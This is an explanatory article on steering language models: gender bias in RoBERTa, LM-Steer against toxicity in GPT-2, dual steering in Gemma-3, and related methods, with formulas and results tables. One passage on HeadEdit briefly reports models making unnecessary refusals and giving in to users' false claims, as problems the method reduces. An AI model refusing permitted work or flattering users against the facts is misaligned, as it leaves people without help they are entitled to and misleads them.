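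An overall lean towards male words could explain the asymmetry, even if sentences about women contain equally strong clues to gender. In general fiction, the odds of a male against a female answer were 5.1 for *man* and 0.49 for *woman*. If the clues were equally strong for both, the odds without any clue would be √(5.1 × 0.49), or about 1.6, which is enough of a lean to produce the asymmetry. Some of this lean may come from the general sense of *man*, which the researchers removed from the sentences but could not remove from RoBERTa's vocabulary.

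Results for science fiction differed only slightly from those for other novels. Answers for hidden gendered words were neutral two or three percentage points more often, and answers for *man* were female a little more often, but answers for *woman* were male at almost the same rate. Occasionally, the answer was a word for sexual orientation, such as *homosexuals*, when *woman* was hidden. This happened at 21 of nearly 5,000 positions, compared with 3 of about 4,600 for *man*.

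### The objection to a binary axis

Many people object that gender does not have two values, and that tools built on two values harm those who fit neither. Mewes and colleagues cite psychological research that links misgendering to serious distress. Tang and colleagues add that misgendering can reduce people's trust in, and access to, health care and public services. A binary measure can miss misgendering. For example, a model trained to make *he* and *she* equally likely can get a perfect score without ever using *xe* correctly.

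Liu and colleagues reply that their axis "plots words, not persons". They describe how English writers have used certain words and make no claim about gender as people live it. They also call the axis a reduction, because gender is bound up with race, class and sexuality.

This answer is fair as a description of usage, because *he* and *she* have output vectors and the odds between them are a fact about the model, whatever one thinks about gender. But it does not cover software that applies the axis to people. One of the novels describes a beautiful young person "of indeterminate gender". With *person* hidden, RoBERTa still gave about two thirds of the probability to female words such as *woman* and *girl*. That prediction is informative about English prose, but a program that used it to choose someone's pronoun would override what the text says about them.

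Adding a third value doesn't settle how to classify these words. Tang and colleagues' test accepts only "non-binary" as the answer for a person called *xe*, although a pronoun does not determine a person's gender identity. Mewes and colleagues note that German speakers have not agreed on gender-neutral forms, and that some people prefer to use no pronoun at all. They therefore want their benchmark to be used for diagnosing models, not for prescribing how people should speak.

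## Steering by transforming the output vectors: sentiment and toxicity in GPT-2

Sentiment and toxicity have few concept pairs. For example, *idiot* has no polite counterpart in the way that *king* has *queen*. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces LM-Steer, a method that uses labelled texts instead of pairs and changes only the model's output vectors. LM-Steer can raise a word's logit in one context and lower it in another, which adding a fixed vector to the context vector cannot do.

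### One matrix for the whole vocabulary

LM-Steer replaces each output vector u(w) with

u(w) + ε W u(w)

W is a learned square matrix that is the same for every word, and ε sets the direction and strength of steering. Each vector in GPT-2 large has 1,280 entries, so W contains 1.6 million numbers, about 0.2% of the model's parameter count.

Training uses two sets of texts, such as positive and negative reviews. It adjusts W to make the positive texts as probable as possible when ε is 0.001 and the negative texts as probable as possible when ε is −0.001. Because both sets share one W, positive and negative steering of the same strength change a word's logit in a given context by equal and opposite amounts. A second matrix, which has the same sign for both sets, captures what they have in common, such as being reviews. For most of their results, Han and colleagues generated text with ε at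 0.005 or −0.005, five times the strength used in training.

The new logit is

c · (u(w) + ε W u(w)) = c · u(w) + ε c · W u(w)

Adding ε Wᵀc to the context vector c gives the same result as transforming the output vectors. Han and colleagues' program uses this method because it is faster and avoids changing the input vectors, which GPT-2 also uses as output vectors. LM-Steer is therefore also a way of changing the context vector, but unlike in ordinary steering, the amount added depends on the context.

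### Fixed and context-dependent bonuses

Adding the same vector to every context vector gives each word a fixed bonus or penalty, as the formula for steering at the output layer showed. Han and colleagues call this a *soft blacklist*. It works badly for words that are good in one context and bad in another, such as "cold", which is usually good when it describes beer and bad when it describes soup.

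Suppose, with invented numbers, that the context vector is (1, 0) after "The beer was" and (−1, 0) after "The soup was", and that the output vectors are (0, 1) for *cold* and (0, −1) for *warm*. All four logits are then zero. One could try to steer towards favourable reviews by adding (0, 1) to the context vector, or by transforming the output vectors with a matrix W that turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), with ε set to 1.

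| Context | Word | Logit change from the added vector | Logit change from W |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beer was | cold | +1 | +1 |
| The beer was | warm | −1 | −1 |
| The soup was | cold | +1 | −1 |
| The soup was | warm | −1 | +1 |

The added vector makes "cold" more likely for both beer and soup. W connects the entry that distinguishes the beer and soup contexts with the entry that distinguishes the words "cold" and "warm", so it makes "cold" more likely for beer and "warm" more likely for soup.

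Han and colleagues give the example of a model that always writes AB and should instead write AB and BA equally often. No finite bonus can achieve this, because BA starts with a probability of zero. The problem remains with less extreme numbers. Suppose the model starts with A 99% of the time and follows either letter with the other one 99% of the time. To make B as likely as A at the start, the bonus must multiply B's odds by 99. The same bonus also applies to the second letter, so half of the texts that start with B become BB.

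They also prove that LM-Steer can produce any two distributions over texts of limited length, one with W and the other with −W. But the proof uses context and output vectors designed for this purpose, with a separate entry for every possible partial text, and it leaves out the softmax. So it doesn't show that vectors with 1,280 entries are enough to steer GPT-2 to any chosen distribution.

In GPT-2, LM-Steer can do at least everything that an added vector can. The final normalisation makes the entries of each context vector average zero, then rescales and shifts them, so one particular weighted sum of the final entries is the same in every context. If W's effect depends on the context only through that sum, each word gets a fixed bonus, as it would from an added vector. Where the added vector does better in the experiments, the training or the chosen strength is therefore a more likely reason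 than a limit on what W can express.

### The theorem behind the method

Han and colleagues tried using a matrix to transform a language model's output vectors. They got the idea from an informal theorem that, under certain assumptions, changing the style of the model's text is equivalent to a linear transformation of those vectors.

The formal version uses a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random from word to word and determines how likely each word is. Every state has a vector with two parts, one for meaning and one for a condition such as sentiment. If two kinds of text start with the same meaning but different conditions, a matrix that rescales the condition entries can turn one starting point into the other. Under the assumptions, this rescaling has the same effect before the first word as it does just before the model chooses the current one, so it can be applied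 at the output layer.

The assumptions are strong. The entries of the state vectors must be uncorrelated in a strict sense, and the probability of a word must equal c · u(w), with no softmax. In all four attempts, a computer search for a 200-state model came very close to meeting the conditions on the state vectors. This shows that such models can exist, but not that English or GPT-2 resembles one.

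### Less toxic, but also less fluent

For toxicity, Han and colleagues trained W on online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. GPT-2 then generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts, and Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector, scored each continuation from 0 to 1. In the table, toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations scores above 0.5. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the generated text is to GPT-2 large, so a lower value means more predictable text. DExperts is an earlier method that adjusts the logits using two additional models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text.

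| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| GPT-2 large, DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 |
| GPT-2 large, soft blacklist | 0.270 | 0.154 | 18.3 |
| GPT-2 large, LM-Steer | 0.249 | 0.089 | 28.3 |

LM-Steer produced less toxic text than the soft blacklist, but the soft blacklist's text was clearly more fluent. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) warns that very low perplexity often signals repetitive or unnatural text, especially when diversity is also low. Repetition probably explains little of the gap in fluency here, though, because 81% of the two-word sequences in the soft blacklist's output were distinct, compared with 84% for LM-Steer.

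The table gives only one strength for each method, so it cannot show which would be less toxic at equal fluency. On a separate set of prompts, raising ε from 0.001 to 0.008 lowered LM-Steer's toxicity probability from 0.560 to 0.118 but raised its perplexity from 24.2 to 31.3. Even at the lowest ε, perplexity was well above the soft blacklist's 18.3, so weaker steering would probably not have made LM-Steer as fluent.

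Retraining all the word vectors gave a toxicity probability of 0.095 and a perplexity of 20.4. The toxicity probability differed from LM-Steer's by less than the variation between LM-Steer's training runs (0.009), and the text was much more predictable. The average maximum toxicity was higher (0.289), which supports Han and colleagues' view that retraining is inferior to LM-Steer, but LM-Steer's main advantage here is that it has far fewer numbers to learn.

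Human judges found a smaller difference in toxicity than the detector measured. Four students compared LM-Steer's continuations with those of unsteered GPT-2. They judged LM-Steer's less toxic in 24.5% of comparisons and GPT-2's less toxic in 19%, with ties in the rest. If each student judged all 50 pairs, that is 49 judgements against 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students did not compare LM-Steer with the soft blacklist.

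### Sentiment depends more on context

For sentiment, Han and colleagues trained on reviews and tested on prompts from web text. They labelled the continuations with an automatic classifier, and the table shows the share labelled positive.

| Steering and prompts | Unsteered GPT-2 | Soft blacklist | LM-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards positive, negative prompts | 0% | 26% | 41% |
| Towards positive, neutral prompts | 50% | 86% | 91% |
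| Perplexity | 29.3 | 99.5 | 41.2 |
| Towards negative, positive prompts | 99% | 74% | 55% |
| Towards negative, neutral prompts | 50% | 14% | 8% |
| Perplexity | 29.3 | 51.0 | 57.7 |

LM-Steer moved sentiment further in all four tests. The difference was small on neutral prompts and large on prompts with the opposite sentiment. LM-Steer was also much more fluent than the soft blacklist when steering towards positive sentiment, but slightly less fluent when steering towards negative.

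The results on toxicity may differ because toxicity depends more on particular words than sentiment does. When Han and colleagues broke W down into its strongest components, the words most affected included *stupid*, *idiot* and *dumb*. These are insults in most contexts, so a fixed penalty on them does little harm. Words such as *cold* and *unpredictable* can express positive or negative sentiment, depending on what they describe.

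Adding the matrices for sentiment and toxicity controls both at once. However, steering towards negative sentiment can unintentionally make the text more toxic, though the two concepts also go together in ordinary text.

A linear map between two models' word vectors, estimated from 4,000 shared words, can transfer a learned W from one model to the other. With the W transferred from GPT-2 large, the average maximum toxicity was 0.307 for GPT-2 small and 0.308 for GPT-2 medium. Matrices trained directly on these models gave lower toxicity, 0.296 and 0.215 respectively.

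These scores are dated, since GPT-2 is from 2019 and most of the competing methods are from 2022 or earlier. Steering may not always make larger models less fluent. In GPT-J, for example, LM-Steer lowered toxicity probability from 0.229 to 0.124 while perplexity stayed about the same (18.7 before and 18.3 after).

### Later methods at the output layer

Researchers have continued to develop both kinds of bonus. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), An, Park and colleagues scored words by comparing how often each occurs in contrasting texts, such as easy and difficult ones. At each step, their program adds 1.5 to the logits of the higher-scoring half of the model's 100 most likely tokens. The bonus has a fixed size, but only words that are already likely in the context can get it. When Llama 3.1 8B rewrote news articles for a chosen reading level with this method, a language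 model used as a judge identified the intended level 84.5% of the time, compared with 37.1% when the researchers only asked for that level in the prompt. Accuracy was lower with a bonus of 1 and with bonuses of 2 or more, which favoured words that were typical of the level but suited the context less well.

A bonus that applies at every position can improve results overall and still do harm at some positions. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a vector to improve mathematical reasoning and added it at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its main effect was to make *To* more likely as the first word of the answer. Putting *To* at the end of the prompt produced about three quarters of the improvement without the vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, the equivalent word was *Step*, and adding it to the prompt worked better than the vector when the model always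 chose its most likely token. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbed later steps because it cannot adapt to the position in the text.

In *DAPI*, Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) made the bonus depend on context by switching between vectors. They trained probes on GPT-2 large for insults, identity hate, obscenity, threats and other toxicity. At each step, the program subtracts the probe vector most similar to the current context, or none if all the similarities are negative. On prompts designed to provoke toxic text, average toxicity was 0.415 without steering, 0.224 with one fixed vector and 0.140 with switching. Varying the steering strength as well lowered it to 0.089.

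The words closest to the identity-hate vector include *homosexuals*, *gays* and *lesbians*. Subtracting the vector therefore makes the model less likely to mention these groups, even in a friendly sentence. Anyone judging the method by a toxicity score would count this unintended change as a success.

The closest later relative of LM-Steer is the method of He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*. It changes each output vector to

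u(w) − α V Vᵀu(w)

where the columns of V are a few perpendicular directions. This is LM-Steer's formula with ε = α and W = −VVᵀ. The researchers compute V from pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompt, without training. With α at 1, the formula is ordinary erasure, and larger values reverse the component instead of removing it. The method improved accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three problems: unnecessary refusals, unnecessary use of tools, and giving in to users' false claims. In Qwen3-4B, for example, unnecessary tool use fell from 97.8% to 52.9%, and the accuracy of decisions about tools rose from 57.0% to 66.1%. Edits of the same size along random directions had almost no effect, even where a probe could predict the model's behaviour from those directions.

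### What might carry over to gender

The formula applies to any concept, though Han and colleagues did not test it on gender. It could avoid some of the side effects of the gender vector in LLaMA-2, which made *woman* and *lady* more likely after "Long live the". A suitable W could favour *queen* in that context and *woman* in others, without affecting recipes. It could also cover words with no counterpart of the other gender, such as *pregnant*, because training requires only labelled texts.

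Labelled texts about women and men also differ in the professions they mention, so a W trained on them would probably favour *nurse* as well as *she*. The matrix for shared features would not prevent this, because it absorbs only what both sets have in common. Off-target changes would also be harder to find than with a fixed vector, where one inner product per word gives the change in that word's logit in every context. With W, the change depends on the context, so the logit of *friend* could stay the same in one context and fall in another.

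The closest experiment on gender suggests that using a matrix is not always better than adding a fixed vector. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) changed the context vectors of Llama-2-7B just before the output layer while the model continued short biographies. They compared a fixed vector with a matrix plus a vector, chosen to give one gender's context vectors the same average and covariance as the other's. They also tested their own non-linear method, which uses a small network to compute the change. The second column shows how often words of the target gender became more likely than words of the original gender at the first step.

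| Change | Target gender favoured | Perplexity | Words of target / original gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.28 | 27 / 13 |
| Fixed vector | 92.6% | 2.36 | 32 / 3 |
| Matrix and vector | 90.2% | 3.53 | 109 / 0 |
| Non-linear method | 94.8% | 2.65 | 51 / 0 |

The matrix left no words of the original gender, but it made the text less predictable and produced four times as many words of the target gender as the unsteered text contained. The fixed vector hardly affected fluency but left three words of the original gender. At the strength shown, the non-linear method did well at both removing words of the original gender and preserving fluency.

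This matrix came from the statistics of the context vectors, whereas LM-Steer trains W to predict labelled text, so LM-Steer could do better or worse. Nobody seems to have trained such a W on gender or measured its effect on neutral words.

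## Changing a concept without disturbing other words: Gemma-3

Steering "He is my" from male to female should shift probability from *father* to *mother* without changing the probability of *friend*. Adding a fixed vector to the context vector often changes the probability of *friend* as well. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues introduce *dual steering*, which makes the same change in gender along a different path. They tested it on Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images.

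### Steering the toy vocabulary

In the toy vocabulary, the output vectors are (−1, 1) for *father*, (1, 1) for *mother* and (0, 1) for *friend*, and the context vector for "He is my" is (−1, 1). Steering towards female raises the context vector's first entry from −1 to 1. Halfway there, at (0, 1), every word has a logit of 1 and a probability of one third. The logit of *friend* has not changed, but its probability has risen from 0.245 to 0.333 because exp(logit) fell from 7.39 to 2.72 for *father* and rose only from 1 to 2.72 for *mother*, which lowered their total.

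Park and colleagues call this kind of gain by unrelated words *leakage*. No context vector can avoid it with these word vectors, because *friend* lies exactly at the midpoint between *father* and *mother*, so the odds between those two words determine the probability of *friend*. Real neutral words differ from the midpoint, so suppose *friend* has a third entry of 1, while *father* and *mother* have 0. The context vector's third entry can now make *friend* more or less likely without changing the odds between *father* and *mother*.

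| Point on the path | Context vector | father | mother | friend | Average output vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−1, 1, 0) | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | (−0.575, 1, 0.245) |
| Halfway, ordinary steering | (0, 1, 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | (0, 1, 0.333) |
| Halfway, adjusted | (0, 1, −0.434) | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.245 | (0, 1, 0.245) |
| End | (1, 1, 0) | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | (0.575, 1, 0.245) |

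Lowering the third entry to −0.434 keeps *friend* at 0.245, and all the probability that *father* loses goes to *mother*. By the end of the path, the third entry has to return to 0. The path that keeps the probability of *friend* unchanged is therefore curved, and adding a fixed vector at increasing strength cannot follow it.

### The average output vector as a second set of coordinates

The last column of the table gives the average of the output vectors, weighted by the words' probabilities:

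φ(c) = sum over all words w of P(w | c) · u(w)

Two context vectors have the same average only if they give every word the same probability, so the average provides a second set of coordinates for the model's predictions. Park and colleagues call these the *dual* coordinates. The adjusted path is a straight line in the dual coordinates because only the first entry changes. Ordinary steering follows a curve in them, although it moves the context vector in a straight line.

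The model's predictions also differ along the two kinds of straight line. Halfway between two context vectors, each word's logit is the average of its logits in the two contexts, so its probability is proportional to the square root of the product of its probabilities in those contexts. This favours words that fit both. When Park and colleagues moved between a context that favoured *Paris* and one that favoured *Berlin*, both city names lost probability near the middle, while words such as *the* and *called* gained. Between the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog", the image model's predictions came to favour a black-and-white dog.

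Halfway between two average output vectors, the prediction is closer to a mixture, in which *Paris* and *Berlin* each keep about half of their original probability. The mixture may not be exact, because a model with far more words than dimensions cannot produce every possible distribution. Like *the* between the two cities, *friend* gains probability in the toy vocabulary because it fits both contexts, "He is my" and "She is my", equally well.

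### Why a probe does not belong in a context vector

A probe's weight vector β multiplies the context vector to give a score, as an output vector does. Output vectors and context vectors change in different ways between the two equivalent toy models with *king* and *queen*, and β must change as the output vectors do for the probe's scores to stay the same. Adding β to a context vector therefore combines two kinds of vector, and the result depends on which of the equivalent models is used.

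Dual steering instead adds the probe to the average output vector, which is the same kind of object:

φ(new c) = φ(c) + t β

It then finds the context vector with this new average. In the toy vocabulary, the probe (1, 0, 0) and t = 0.575 give exactly the adjusted row of the table.

### Probability that moves only within pairs

Park and colleagues want steering to move probability only between the two words in each concept pair. *Mother* should gain exactly the probability that *father* loses, *aunt* should gain what *uncle* loses, and the probability of *friend* should not change. They call the probabilities that should stay the same the *off-target distribution*. It consists of the combined probability of each pair and the individual probability of each neutral word.

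By this standard, turning *king* into *woman* is an error even though the gender is right, because probability moves from the *king*/*queen* pair to another pair. Ordinary steering made this kind of error in LLaMA-2 after "Long live the". Oddly, the standard also treats gendered words without a partner, such as *pregnant*, as neutral, so steering "He is" towards female should not make *pregnant* any more likely.

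### What dual steering minimises

The theorem behind the method measures change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q over the same words:

D(P ‖ Q) = sum over all words w of P(w) · log [P(w) / Q(w)]

D(before ‖ after) is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Many context vectors give the probe the score the experimenter wants. Park and colleagues prove that if one of these vectors minimises D(before ‖ after) among them, it lies on the dual steering path. This part of the theorem holds for any vector used as a probe.

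The second part needs more assumptions and concerns the off-target distribution. If the model's predictions have the right form, the total divergence splits into two terms:

D(before ‖ after) = m · D(gender before ‖ gender after) + D(off-target before ‖ off-target after)

Here m is the total probability of the paired words before steering. If the probe's score fixes the probability of "female", the first term is the same for every candidate. The context vector with the smallest total divergence then also changes the off-target distribution least.

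In the toy vocabulary, the total is 0.266 halfway along the ordinary path and 0.248 halfway along the dual path. The whole difference comes from the change in *friend*.

The order of the two distributions matters. For D(after ‖ before), m becomes the total probability of the paired words *after* steering, so a method can lower the divergence by moving probability out of the pairs and into neutral words. Halfway through the toy example, this reversed divergence is 0.309 for ordinary steering and 0.328 for dual steering, so ordinary steering disturbs less by this measure. Neither order is the only correct measure of disturbance, but Park and colleagues' choice is the one that matches their ideal of leaving *friend* alone.

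The second part relies on two strong assumptions. The first is that the probe's score alone determines the concept's probability, even for context vectors that no text would produce. The second is that the predictions combine a single probability for gender with the off-target distribution. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the second assumption holds exactly when all word pairs have the same odds. For example, if "He is my" makes *father* seven times as likely as *mother*, it must also make *king* seven times as likely as *queen*.

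Real pairs are unlikely to agree so closely, and Park, Choe and Veitch's earlier theory did not require them to. Equal odds in the original context are not enough, because the condition must hold for the context vectors that steering could reach. Park and colleagues accept that the condition may fail in practice, but they argue that ordinary and dual steering still differ in how much probability they shift to words outside the pairs.

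### Following the path in small steps

Finding the context vector for a given average has no simple formula, so the program approaches it in small steps. When the context vector changes slightly, the average changes by the covariance matrix of the output vectors times that step. Each step therefore has to solve

Cov(u | c) · step = ε β

where ε is a small number and the covariance weights each word by its current probability. At the start of the toy example, the solution lowers the third entry by 0.76 for every unit added to the first. At the halfway point it leaves the third entry unchanged, and after that it raises it again. The causal inner product leads to an equation of the same form, but its covariance counts all words equally and never changes.

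The equation fails when the model is nearly certain of one word. Suppose *father* has a probability of 0.9999 and *mother* has the rest. The variance along the gender direction is then only 0.0004, so the equation gives a step of 25 to raise the average's first entry by 0.01. The step actually needed is about 2, because the variance grows quickly once *mother* has some probability. The equation also has practically no solution if the only likely words are *father* and *uncle*, because the covariance then contains almost no information about the difference between *father* and *mother*.

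The averages also have limits, because an average of output vectors must lie somewhere between them. In the toy vocabulary, the first entry cannot exceed 0.755 while *friend* stays at 0.245, since the probability of *father* is zero at that point. A larger t would require an average that no context vector can produce.

Park and colleagues deal with both problems by adding a small constant α to the diagonal of the covariance matrix:

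(Cov(u | c) + α I) · v = β

The program then takes a step of fixed length along v and computes a new covariance. With α at 0.005, adding it has little effect in directions where the likely words vary a lot. In directions where they do not vary at all, v is β/α, which points the same way as ordinary steering. When nearly all the probability is on *father*, the first step is therefore close to an ordinary one, and later steps follow the dual path once *mother* has gained some probability. The measurements are consistent with this: the change in the average pointed only partly along the probe at first, aligned more closely over the next few steps, and drifted away again near the limit.

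To save time, the program uses only the 20,000 most likely words at each step and solves the equation approximately in 20 rounds. The constant α has a theoretical drawback because it treats all directions of the context vector alike. Picozzi (2026) found in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* that a similar correction gave the same step in equivalent versions of a model only when the added term changed along with the coordinates. With a plain identity matrix, the step changed substantially. So the practical algorithm still depends somewhat on the arbitrary choice of vectors, a dependence the theory was meant to remove.

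### Verbs, French and photographs

Gender is the running example in the paper and in Park and colleagues' summary for a general audience. But the language concepts they name in their tests are three changes of verb form (*maintain* to *maintains*, to the *-ing* form and to the past tense) and the change from English to French. They collected likely next words after openings such as "I don't want to" and had Claude identify the verbs and supply their counterparts. This produced more than 300 pairs, none chosen for gender. The case for using dual steering on *he* and *she* therefore rests on the theory and on the method's success with other concepts.

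The researchers drew contexts from the first 256 tokens of each of 10,000 web texts. They kept the positions where the three most likely next tokens all expressed the same value of the concept and together had a probability of at least 0.7. They used some of these contexts to find the concept direction and the rest for testing.

In MetaCLIP-2, the context is a caption and the candidates are images instead of words. The researchers used photographs and computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, with concepts such as dog to cat, carrot to broccoli and blue to red. A picture of a cat with a bicycle pairs with a picture of a dog with a bicycle. A picture of both animals has no counterpart, so it counts as neutral, like a word that fits both values.

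Three measures show how much each method disturbs the off-target distribution. The table applies them to the halfway points of the toy example.

| Measure | Ordinary steering | Dual steering |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability of the paired words (0.755 at the start) | 0.667 | 0.755 |
| Divergence of the off-target distribution | 0.019 | 0 |
| Change in the ranking of the off-target items | 0 | 0 |

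The ranking measure adds up, over all items,

P(item before) · |1/(rank after) − 1/(rank before)|

In the toy example, this measure is zero for both methods because the parent words, counted together, still rank above *friend*. If *friend* ranked above them, it would be 0.5. Changes near the top of the list count most, so the measure can detect a reordering that hardly affects the divergence.

One test sentence was "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and", which Gemma continues with verbs such as *maintain* and *operate*. Dual steering towards the third person moved their probability directly to *maintains* and *operates*. With ordinary steering, much of that probability first went to the word *to*. For the caption "a photo of one cat", dual steering towards dogs changed the most likely image directly from a cat to a dog, while ordinary steering first made it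 an image of a cat and a dog together.

Both methods eventually gave the target value almost all of the pairs' probability. The researchers compared them at points where they had changed the concept equally, so neither could look better by changing it less. For English to French, yellow to green and carrot to broccoli, dual steering did better on all three measures when both methods used a direction computed from average output vectors. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no overall figure for the size of the advantage.

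### Where ordinary steering did as well

Park and colleagues also computed directions by subtracting the average context vector for one value of a concept from the average for the other. With these directions, ordinary steering kept the total probability of the pairs nearly constant for several concepts and changed the off-target distribution only slightly. But it could still reorder the off-target items, so the researchers continue to prefer dual steering.

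This exception is important because many steering methods use such a difference. It also makes sense in theory, because a difference between context vectors is the right kind of object to add to a context vector. But the researchers also used this difference as a probe for dual steering, which still did well even though, by their own argument, this mixes the two kinds of object the other way around. The type of vector therefore cannot fully explain the results.

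Ordinary steering also tends to do well when nearly all of the probability is on paired words and the direction favours those words over neutral ones. The test contexts nearly met the first condition, since at least 70% of the probability was on three words that expressed the concept. This may have made ordinary steering look better than it would after "He is my", where neutral words are also likely. For the same reason, the tests provide little evidence about contexts where the concept hardly comes up, such as the middle of a recipe.

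### A bad probe makes a precise mistake

Dual steering changes the probe's score while changing the distribution as little as possible. If the probe measures something besides gender, that changes too. Suppose training produced the probe (1, 0, 0.5) for the toy vocabulary, perhaps because the texts about women mentioned friends more often. Dual steering moves the average along this probe until *father* and *mother* are equally likely, which raises the probability of *friend* from 0.245 to 0.532. Ordinary steering with the same probe raises it only to 0.452, so here dual steering disturbs *friend* more.

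Park and colleagues checked how well their probes met the theorem's assumption. The probes separated the test contexts for the two values well, but at the same probe score, steered context vectors usually gave the target value a lower probability than real contexts did. The score therefore did not determine the concept's probability, so the guarantee about off-target changes does not strictly apply to these experiments. The advantage of dual steering in the tests is an empirical result, and it might not extend to a concept such as gender, where probes easily pick up professions and topics.

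### Odds within a pair are not probabilities

Park and colleagues also criticize earlier work, including their own on LLaMA-2, for evaluating steering by the log-odds of a few word pairs such as *queen* and *king*. Two words' probabilities can change even when the log-odds between them stay constant, because the softmax's shared divisor can change.

For example, if the original toy vocabulary also contained a second neutral word, *neighbour*, with the same output vector as *friend*, the odds between the two would be one to one at every steering strength. Yet ordinary steering from "He is my" to the halfway point would raise the probability of each word from 0.197 to 0.25. An experimenter who looked only at their odds would find no off-target change.

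Equal changes in log-odds can also produce very different changes in probability. In the three-word vocabulary, each unit of ordinary steering raises the log-odds of *mother* against *father* by 2. Over four units, the probability of *mother* rises from 0.090 to 0.333, 0.665, 0.867 and 0.950, so the second unit adds four times as much as the fourth.

The objection is a valid criticism of tests that track a few pairs of words, but it does not make the earlier theorem wrong. Steering also cannot keep everything else constant. If the probability of *friend* stays at 0.245 while that of *father* falls from 0.665 to 0.378, the odds of *friend* against *father* rise by about three quarters. Researchers therefore have to choose which quantities steering should leave unchanged, and for neutral words Park and colleagues choose the probability.

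### Later words and earlier layers

The tests on Gemma measure only the next word, but steering a whole text also has an indirect effect, because each changed word becomes part of the context for the words that follow. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate this effect from the direct one in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*. They steer just before the output layer to raise a score, such as a rating of the answer, and subtract a penalty based on the same covariance matrix that dual steering uses.

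For one word and a small steering vector, the divergence is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each word weighted by its probability. At the start of the toy example, a unit step along either path changes the odds of *mother* against *father* equally, but this variance is 0.424 along the ordinary path and 0.317 along the dual path. Entesari and colleagues prove that, for a text of fixed length, the error from ignoring the indirect effect shrinks with the square of the steering strength. Their penalty is therefore accurate for gentle steering, but the proof does not show that it is accurate for strong steering.

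Dual steering also works only at the last layer, whereas most steering happens earlier in the network. Park and colleagues leave the earlier layers to future research. The covariance that the method relies on can be unreliable at those layers. Kerce (2026), in *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers*, measured it at the intermediate layers of standard transformers with 516 dimensions and found an effective rank of 8, meaning almost all the variation lay in about eight directions.

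Wang and colleagues take a different approach. They keep the covariance from the output layer and work out how a small change at an earlier layer will affect the last context vector. If J is the matrix that describes this effect, the cost of a small step s at the earlier layer is

½ · (J s)ᵀ · Cov(u | c) · (J s)

Their method, FishBack, looks for the step that changes the concept by a given amount while disturbing other words least, then repeats the calculation from the new position. They tested it on the same three verb forms as Park and colleagues. The table shows how many times larger the off-target divergence was with other methods than with FishBack, as a median over cases where both methods reached the same target. For the two larger models, it covers only early and middle layers.

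| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a fixed difference between averages | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| FishBack with ordinary distances instead of the covariance | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| The best of five other methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The advantage is uneven. On GPT-2 Small, the fixed difference disturbed other words less than FishBack in about three cases out of ten. Using the covariance made no significant difference at the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, about three quarters of the way through the network.

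In these tests, Wang and colleagues also measure off-target change more narrowly than Park and colleagues do. They remove the paired words and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one before comparing them, so the measure would be zero even if steering doubled the probability of every neutral word. In the toy vocabulary, *friend* is the only neutral word, so the measure could never detect the leakage that dual steering was designed to prevent.

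Picozzi tested the formula for the total disturbance by making small changes at three depths in eleven models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The measured divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted one in all 99 cases, with a median ratio of 1.000. The geometry of the output layer can therefore predict the total disturbance from a small change deep inside a network. The share that falls on words such as *friend* still depends on the probe and on which words the experimenter paired.

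## Steering gender inside the network, and what predicts success

Most steering happens before the output layer. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each layer reads a *hidden vector* for every word in the text and adds its result to it. The last hidden vector, once normalised, is the context vector. If a vector v is added at layer 20, it stays in the sum until the end, and the later layers also respond to the altered input. The formula for steering at the output layer covers only v's presence in the sum, and only up to the final normalisation.

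### The model's own answers as labels

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, looked for a gender direction at these earlier layers in eight chat and instruction-following models with 1.8 to 13 billion parameters. They asked each model which gender was mentioned in a sentence and began the answer with words such as "The gender mentioned is", so that the next word should be a gendered one. The sentences came from a collection that ChatGPT wrote around stereotypically male and female adjectives. Most stated the person's gender explicitly, so the researchers replaced the gendered words with neutral ones in half of the collection.

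Each prompt x gets a disparity score, which adds up the probabilities of female words such as *she* and *woman* and subtracts those of the corresponding male words:

s(x) = P(female words | x) − P(male words | x)

Prompts with a score above 0.05 count as female, those below −0.05 as male and the rest as neutral. This sorting uses the model's own predictions, so nobody has to label the prompts.

The usual steering vector is the average hidden vector of the female prompts minus that of the male prompts. Cyberey and colleagues instead weight each prompt by its score and measure from the average of the neutral prompts, n. If h(x) is the hidden vector at the last word of the prompt, the female part is

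sum over female prompts of s(x) (h(x) − n) / sum over female prompts of s(x)

and the male part has the same form. The method scales both parts to length one and subtracts the male part from the female one. The scaling is essential: without it, n would cancel in the subtraction and the neutral prompts would make no difference. With it, a gender whose prompts lie far from neutral cannot dominate the direction.

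To choose a layer, the researchers project new prompts onto each layer's vector and check whether the sign of the projection matches the sign of the disparity score. The error is

√(average over prompts of s(x)² if the signs differ, and 0 if they agree)

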